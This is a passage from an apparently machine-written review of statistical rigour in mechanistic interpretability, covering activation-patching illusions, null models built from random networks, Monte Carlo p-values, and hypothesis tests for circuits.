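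This result depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Removing part of the direction leaves a vector shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues patched along this short vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace that the vector spans, which means scaling it back to unit length. Wu and colleagues state in their reply that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but rescaling removes the illusion. The rescaled vector is $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$, which gives a patched activation of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of $3.2+1.8=5$.

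The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes the rescaled test, because removing the ignored part leaves the same vector. Only one direction affects the toy network's output, so the test cannot distinguish between explanations there. In GPT-2, 768 dimensions of the MLP can affect its output, and the test clearly separated the two learned directions.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 experiment failed to find anything in the MLP, since its interchange intervention accuracy of 4% is far below the model's 92% accuracy on the task. They had seen values of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in scores because several components can each supply part of a signal, and three components that each close half of the gap would together switch the answer. Both measures are informative here, since the patch moved the scores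 substantially but rarely changed the prediction.

The deeper disagreement is about what a successful patch shows. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about distributed representations, and think well-documented examples would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure. But a functional explanation describes what the model does without intervention. In ordinary runs, the MLP made almost no net contribution to the signal, and a random MLP had a similar direction. The patch shows what an MLP of this shape can do with an unusual activation, which is much weaker evidence about how GPT-2 finds the name.

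### Learned directions that outdo the whole activation

In the table, even the reliable direction closed more of the gap than patching the whole residual stream did. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the change in the activation and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, patching the whole activation has the effect $w\cdot\Delta$, and patching along a unit vector $v$ has the effect $(w\cdot v)(v\cdot\Delta)$. The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, so one direction's effect can exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

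If $w$ and $\Delta$ are the same for every pair of prompts and the angle between them is $\theta$, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between them. Its effect relative to the whole is

$$\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2\cos\theta}.$$

This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 3 if their cosine is 0.2. If they are perpendicular, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still does. This is the dormant pathway again, with $\Delta$ as the disconnected direction and $w$ as the dormant one. Since vectors in high-dimensional spaces are often close to perpendicular, a search for the direction with the largest effect can find one with a much larger effect than patching the whole activation.

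Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this at the final residual stream of the last token, where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as changing the input. On film reviews, DAS trained with the usual cross-entropy loss moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as changing the input did, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the effect grows. When DAS was instead trained to match the effect of changing the input, it came close to doing so across fourteen models, so the excess came mostly from the training objective.

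Inside the network, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at most locations, including some where that patch had no significant effect. A map of where DAS succeeds can therefore mark locations that the model does not use. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by how strongly they change the output, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole activation.

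Patching the whole activation requires no training, so it is an easy control to run for a learned direction. However, it can miss two signals inside one component that cancel each other. A learned direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation may have separated these signals, but further evidence would be needed to show that the network uses them separately. Interchange intervention accuracy can also miss this difference in effect, because it counts only whether the answer switched.

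### Searches that succeed on untrained networks

DAS can choose only a linear subspace. In 2025, Denis Sutter and others proved that if the map between activations and an algorithm's variables can instead be arbitrarily complex, then under mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. They also trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on choosing the right name, a task those models cannot do.

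Transformers are almost certainly injective, as discussed above in connection with probes, which helps to explain how this happens. Even a random network's activation determines the prompt. A flexible map can recover the names from that activation, work out which one the algorithm would choose after the swap, and write back whatever activation makes the network produce that name. The map does the task, and the network only has to preserve its input and respond to changes in the activation. A linear map is much more restricted, but Tanyel and Ayvaz cite the same study's warning that linear maps can sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy and may also learn the task.

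Circuit searches have fewer options because they can only keep or remove existing components, but Maxime Méloux and others found in 2025 that more than one explanation usually fits the evidence. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of the two inputs is true" and checked every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even after the researchers required them to be faithful and minimal, and random networks had them too.

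A circuit search can succeed even on a random network because the usual score measures how closely the circuit's output matches the full network's, whatever the full network computes. The full network always matches itself, so a search that removes components until the match deteriorates will return some circuit for any set of weights. If a random network's output barely depends on its input, the search may be able to remove nearly everything. A circuit's faithfulness therefore has to be judged against that of other circuits, which formal hypothesis tests for circuits are designed to do.

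Retraining can also change the answer. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained copies of small GPT-style models from different seeds and matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in one early layer but about 0.70 in a middle one. Some of this similarity is architectural, because the first position in every head can attend only to itself, and that is a large part of the pattern in a short prompt. Consistent with this, similarity fell as prompts got longer. A circuit built from middle-layer heads may therefore describe one trained model rather than the architecture or the task.

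### Circuits made of random weights

Layers that were never trained can also carry out a real algorithm. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding matrix. The table compares these models with fully trained ones. In the retrieval task, the model is given a list of markers and their values, followed by one of the markers, and must return that marker's value.

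| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The wide random models solved all four tasks on unseen examples. In the retrieval task, values attended to their markers in the first layer, and the final marker attended to the matching value in the second, as in an induction circuit. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the trained embeddings steer the activations into a small subspace where the random layers happen to compute the right function. Wider networks contain more such subspaces.

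Training only the unembedding gave just 18% on retrieval and 0.4% on unseen modular additions, so a better readout of the final activations could not replace the right encoding of the input. The random layers also stored arbitrary facts poorly. At width 128, they memorised about 5% of a random table, compared with 81% for a fully trained model.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze only the query and key matrices and trained everything else. The models reached 97% on a similar retrieval task and developed induction heads. Accuracy fell to 11% when the researchers replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions that did not depend on the text. The trained parts can evidently learn to produce vectors that random queries and keys will match, as long as attention still depends on those vectors.

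An explanation of these retrieval circuits could be functionally correct, and ablating the relevant heads could confirm it. The explanation would be wrong only if it also claimed that training had shaped those heads' query and key matrices. A researcher who looked only at those matrices would see random numbers and miss the circuit. In the random controls in earlier sections, the embeddings were either untrained or taken from a model with different layers. Here, training has fitted the embeddings to the random layers, so the network is no longer a null model for the task.

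### Random directions as a baseline

Larger changes to an activation usually have larger effects on the output. To claim that a direction is special, researchers therefore compare it with random directions of the same length. How they choose the random directions can determine the result.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee used this comparison to study the errors of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small. An autoencoder's reconstruction differs from the original activation by an error vector. Replacing activations with reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as adding random vectors of the same length as the error. This suggested that the autoencoders were systematically losing something important to the model's predictions.

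Later that year, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the comparison with random directions that had the same covariance as real activations. The errors no longer had an unusually large effect. Their effect had seemed large in the earlier comparison because uniformly random directions have unusually small effects.

GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions. Suppose that 20 directions contain half of the activations' variance, and that later layers respond mostly to those 20. A uniformly random vector has on average 20/768, or 2.6%, of its squared length in those directions, while a random vector with the same covariance as the activations has 50%. If both vectors have the same total length, the part that the model responds to is more than four times as long in the covariance-matched vector. An autoencoder's error comes from real activations and probably resembles the covariance-matched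 vector more.

A covariance-matched baseline already contains some of what the model has learned, because training helps to determine which directions the activations vary along. If a direction has a larger effect than uniform random vectors but not than matched ones, the model may well use it. The comparison shows only that the direction is no more influential than others in which activations commonly vary.

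The better baseline can weaken a result without overturning it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's update partly opposes the previous one, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighbouring updates. In Llama 3.1 8B, a value of −0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero for uniformly random vectors. When they instead drew each vector independently from the real updates of its layer, a typical case of opposition was only about three standard deviations out, which is still unusual.

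Neither baseline shows that one layer responds to another, and the paper uses other evidence for that. In OLMo 7B, the opposition was not visible 5% of the way through training but had appeared by 21%, so the residual connections alone do not produce it. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

The correction also complicates steering, in which researchers add a direction to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. If the next layer cancels part of its input, a direction could have little effect at moderate strength even though the model uses it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this as one reason steering often needs extreme amplification. Random directions may also disrupt the output at such strengths, so a steering experiment needs matched random directions as controls at every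 strength tested.

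## Choosing null models and testing a finding against them

A poorly chosen random direction or random network can make an ordinary result look special. A null model should keep everything that could produce the finding without the claimed mechanism, and remove the mechanism. The table lists the most common choices.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
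| Weights at initialisation | Architecture and starting weights | Everything learned | Does the pattern require training? |
| Weights redrawn to match the trained norms | Architecture and the overall size of each trained matrix | The learned structure within each matrix | Does the pattern require more than a change in the size of the weights? |
| Trained embeddings with random blocks | Learned token vectors | Everything the layers learned | Do the layers add to what the embeddings contain? |
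| One block reset | The rest of the trained model | What that block learned | Does the pattern depend on that block? |
| Rotated activations | Lengths and angles | The link to particular coordinates, or to another network | Is the pattern tied to those coordinates or to a specific mapping? |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the frequency of each label | The link between activations and labels | Are the activations related to the property at all? |
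| Permuted heads | Each head's own weights and its layer | Which head is in which position | Do the connections between particular heads matter, beyond their layers? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture, optimiser and early learning | Whatever the model learned later | When did the pattern appear? |

A null model is useless if it cannot change the score. Rotating the activations, for example, does not change a linear probe's score, because the probe can rotate its weights to match: $(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w\cdot h$ for any rotation $Q$.

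*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how the same problem affects CKA. The experiment fitted a linear map from the activations of one Pythia model to those of another, and accepted the map if either its $R^2$ or the CKA of the two sets of activations exceeded 0.5. Adding a random rotation to the map reduced $R^2$ to about −0.96 but did not change CKA, because its formula does not include the map. The rule accepted 12 of 20 null maps. An intervention test rejected all of them by perturbing one model, carrying the perturbation through the map into the other, and checking whether the outputs changed in the same way.

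### The Monte Carlo test

A single random network does not show how much the score varies by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends applying the same method to the trained network and to $B$ null networks. If the trained network scores $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and null network $b$ scores $T_b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the trained network is one more draw from the null distribution. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so it comes first with probability $1/(B+1)$. If none of 100 null networks scores as high as the trained one, $p = 1/101 = 0.0099$. If four do, $p = 5/101 = 0.0495$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and if five do, $p$ rises to 0.0594.

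Leaving out the 1s would give a p-value of zero in the first case. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), many software packages report such zeros. These zeros are most harmful when researchers run many tests, because a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple testing. If a researcher tested 1,000 attention heads that had no real effect, using 100 null draws for each, about ten would get a p-value of zero by chance.

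The test controls false positives for any number of null networks $B$, but a small $B$ makes borderline results imprecise. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, which uses the same test on proteins, gives the standard deviation of the estimated p-value as about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/B}$. For a p-value near 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.022 with 100 null networks, and reducing it to 0.005 takes about 1,900.

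### Effect size and multiple tests

The p-value depends only on the trained network's rank among the null networks. With 100 null networks, it is 0.0099 whether the trained network beats the best of them narrowly or by a wide margin.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference, so researchers should also report the difference in its original units and the range of the null scores. In a study of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues calculated from the weights how strongly each earlier head could influence a later head's queries. These influence profiles were slightly more similar among heads that shared key and value matrices than among other heads in the same layer (average cosine similarity 0.981 versus 0.958). Across 10,000 permutations, the difference had a standard deviation of only 0.0007, so the p-value was the smallest the test could give. The difference in correlated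 activity was much larger, about a factor of two, but had the same p-value.

Testing many layers or heads creates more chances of a false positive. With independent tests of 12 layers at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0042. But with 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer could pass, however strong its result. The researcher would need at least 239 null networks to test the 12 layers, and 20,479 to test each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads.

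Researchers can use fewer null networks if they take the highest score across all layers in each network and run the test on those maxima. Each null network then has as many chances to produce a high score as the trained one, so 100 are enough. The test also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers, which makes a Bonferroni correction too strict. If null scores differ systematically between layers, the researcher should first put the scores on a common scale.

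### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied formal tests to six published circuits. Two of these came from synthetic transformers, whose weights implement a known program. The other four came from trained models. Three of the tests are strict:

- equivalence, in which the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often
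- independence, in which the score of the network without the circuit should have no statistical relation to the full model's score
- minimality, in which removing any edge (a connection between two components) should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit

The other two tests compare the circuit with random circuits. To pass the sufficiency test, the circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour better than random circuits do. To pass the partial necessity test, removing the circuit should do more damage than removing a random one. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and required evidence that the real one would beat at least 90% of all such circuits. Under a binomial test, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

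Both synthetic circuits passed all three strict tests. The table gives results for the other circuits. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

| Test | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
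| Independence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against edges outside the circuit | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against edges from the whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The sufficiency test gets harder as the random circuits get larger, because a larger one is more likely to contain the real circuit. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. All four are therefore far from arbitrary, but some contain many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges without making it less faithful.

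Passing a strict test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes when the data fail to show a difference, and a test with too few examples can easily miss one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real difference.

They also found that damage can be a poor measure of a circuit's importance. When they replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. The effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead.

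Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, later tested whether a circuit search finds the same circuit again on resampled prompts. They reran searches on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts, and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over three tasks and three models. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

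One tentative suggestion is to call a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 89% of their edges. A fixed threshold is hard to apply when circuits differ in size. In one comparison, two searches on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct returned circuits with 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36.

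Some tools now include such checks. *CircuitKIT* (2026) repeats the search on three resamples of the data, far fewer than the 100 that Méloux and colleagues recommend, and reports the average Jaccard index. *MechRL* (2026) replaces a circuit with a random one of the same size and checks that faithfulness falls.

The circuit with the better faithfulness score may be the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size found by the same search method. The circuit that was more faithful on the validation data was sometimes worse at reproducing the model's answers on held-out data. Beating random circuits therefore does not show that a circuit is the best one available.

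### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines its four types of failure by treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network. The researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, including what would happen under interventions, a class of permitted explanations, and a measure of error $D$. If $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, the expected error is

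$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right].$$

Researchers calculate $L$ from limited data, so it has estimation error. Comparing a result with many random-weight networks addresses part of this error by showing how high a score can be without learning. The comparison does not show how much the finding would change with different prompts or a newly trained copy of the model. Researchers can measure those changes by resampling the prompts and retraining the model.

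When an explanation is misspecified, the error $L$ is high even at its minimum. Comparison with a random-weight null can't detect this, because it only measures whether the explanation does better than the null. A circuit that accounts for 30% of a behaviour may outperform every null and still leave most of the behaviour unexplained, so researchers should also report the remaining error.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest $L$. More data would not help us choose between them, and neither would comparing them with a random-weight null, since they all have the same score.

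If the measurement doesn't match the claim, $L$ may be low without supporting the claim. A random-weight null detects the common case where a probe decodes information from the input. It does not detect cases where the network learned the information but doesn't use it.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested how often labels that pass a null control also describe a latent's function. It labelled each SAE latent with the next token that was most overrepresented when the latent was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null latents failed this test. The paper then ablated strongly enriched latents from four layers of Pythia models, using separate text. A label counted as supported if the ablation harmed predictions of that token significantly more than other predictions. This was true of 45% of the latents, compared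 with 0.5% of controls matched for activity. The labels therefore contain information about function, but fewer than half were supported, even though the test had rejected every null latent. Some of the other 55% may still be correct, because the network can compensate for an ablation or the effect may be too small to detect.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions under which a successful test would single out their explanation. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not switch on a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they read had a section on these assumptions. They report the same for another 30, but judged those from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section.

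### When several explanations fit

Exhaustive searches of tiny logic networks show how many equally good explanations there can be. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found 85 perfect circuits in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They also searched the network for places that could implement two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 mappings in total.

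Larger networks had more explanations. Training on several logical functions at once reduced the number, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. It is unclear how these counts apply to language models, where nobody can check every circuit.

The remedy for ambiguity depends on its cause. A probe or SAE is often underdetermined because many models fit the same activations, and restricting the permitted explanations can help. A circuit may be ambiguous because the network contains several sufficient pathways, as in the toy network with two copying components. In that case researchers need more interventions. If some permitted explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only rule out other explanations. When several remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set.

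Unstable search results may be a symptom of non-identifiability, but they could also come from too little data. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested what differences between circuits mean. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involved copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The circuits had different edges depending on how common the prompt's tokens were, as if the models processed rare tokens separately. But the edges specific to one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most ranges shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

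To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, then found with their method that the circuits differed in both structure and function. The earlier result is therefore unlikely to be due to an insensitive test, although the method could miss differences finer than whole components.

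Whether uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. Two circuits that make the same predictions under every intervention of interest are equally useful for prediction and control. But a researcher who wants to disable a behaviour by removing one pathway needs to know whether the model has another. Uniqueness also matters to anyone who believes the network implements one true algorithm, because the evidence has to distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives.

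### Objections to testing against null models

Random networks compute something useful, so a finding that fails to beat them can still be meaningful. This limits what the test can show. When BERT's layers did no better than random ones on parts of speech, the only claim that failed was that training had made the information easier to decode.

Critics can also object that the choice of null decides the result. Random noise in place of the input is too easy to beat, and a checkpoint from late in training may be too hard, because it already contains the mechanism. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the docstring circuit passed or failed partial necessity depending on where the random edges came from. No null is right for every claim, but researchers can choose several of increasing strictness before seeing the results and report what each one preserves.

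*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* disagrees with those who expect better methods to make these tests unnecessary. It argues that many improvements so far, such as restricted probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. A new method also needs some comparison to show that it is better than the old one.

On a more practical view, an explanation only has to be useful. If the claim is just that a probe detects personal data in a company's documents, the probe's accuracy on new documents may be all that matters. But usefulness also has to be measured against a baseline. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools that describe a model's activations did not help a capable reader who already had the transcript.

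Testing a finding against a null model often takes little compute. Researchers can train a probe without retraining the language model, and they can reuse stored activations for shuffled labels and bootstrap samples. Exploratory work does not need a formal test, as long as the researcher presents its results as hypotheses.

### One claim taken through the full procedure

Suppose a researcher claims that layer 18 of a 24-layer language model represents a place's location. This could mean that a probe can read the location from that layer, that the trained layers made the location easier to read, or that the model uses it. Each of these claims needs its own test. Leavitt and Morcos recommend deciding in advance which results would count against a hypothesis, so the researcher chooses the layer, the score and the null models before running any tests.

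The score is the $R^2$ of a linear probe that predicts latitude and longitude from the activations for place names. The probe is trained on places in some countries and tested on places in others, so it cannot succeed by recognising a country from the training set. Shuffling the coordinates among the places shows what $R^2$ the probe could reach by chance.

The next comparison is with the embeddings and with 100 copies of the model that keep the trained embeddings but have random blocks. Suppose $R^2$ is 0.60 at layer 18 and 0.45 in the embeddings, while the random copies average 0.38 at layer 18 and never exceed 0.42. Then $p = 0.0099$, but the gain of 0.15 over the embeddings is a better measure of what the layers add than the gain of 0.22 over the random copies. If the researcher had picked layer 18 because it scored highest, the test would have to compare the best layer of each network.

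None of this is specific to layer 18, because layers 17 and 19 share most of its residual stream. To claim that block 18 contributes the information, the researcher would need to show that $R^2$ rises from the block's input to its output, and that the rise disappears when only that block has random weights.

To test whether the model uses the location, the researcher replaces the values of one city's activation along the probe's directions with those from another city. The model's answers about which of two cities is further north should change accordingly, while its answers about population should not. One control makes changes of the same length along random directions with the same covariance as real activations. Another patches the whole activation. The researcher should measure the scores of the possible answers as well as the generated text. In one model tested by *What Would Falsify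 It?* (2026), an intervention left the text unchanged in 1,126 of 1,164 cases, which the paper attributes to text being a coarse measure. It also found that a probe could decode a variable with an $R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.97, but the variable failed the tests of whether the models used it specifically.

The model might instead represent only the country each city is in. Because countries are small compared with the world, such a representation could give a high $R^2$ and pass the patching test for cities in different countries. Within a country, only a representation of location should distinguish north from south, so the researcher can repeat the probe and the patch on pairs of cities in the same country.

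Each row of the table applies only if the result also holds on resampled places. The rows after the third also require that the probe beat both the embeddings and the random blocks.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| $R^2$ no higher than with shuffled coordinates | None; the probe found no linear information about location |
| Higher than with shuffled coordinates, but no higher than with random blocks | Location is readable at layer 18, with no sign that the trained layers help |
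| Higher than with random blocks, but no higher than in the embeddings | The trained layers preserve the information better than random layers do |
| Higher than both, but the patch does no more than random directions | The trained layers make location easier to read; whether the model uses it remains open, since other pathways may compensate |
| The patch also changes answers about location and leaves others alone | The model's answers can depend on these directions at layer 18 |
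| The probe and patch also work within countries | The directions contain location in finer detail than the country |
| $R^2$ also rises across block 18, but not when that block is random | Block 18 itself makes location easier to read |
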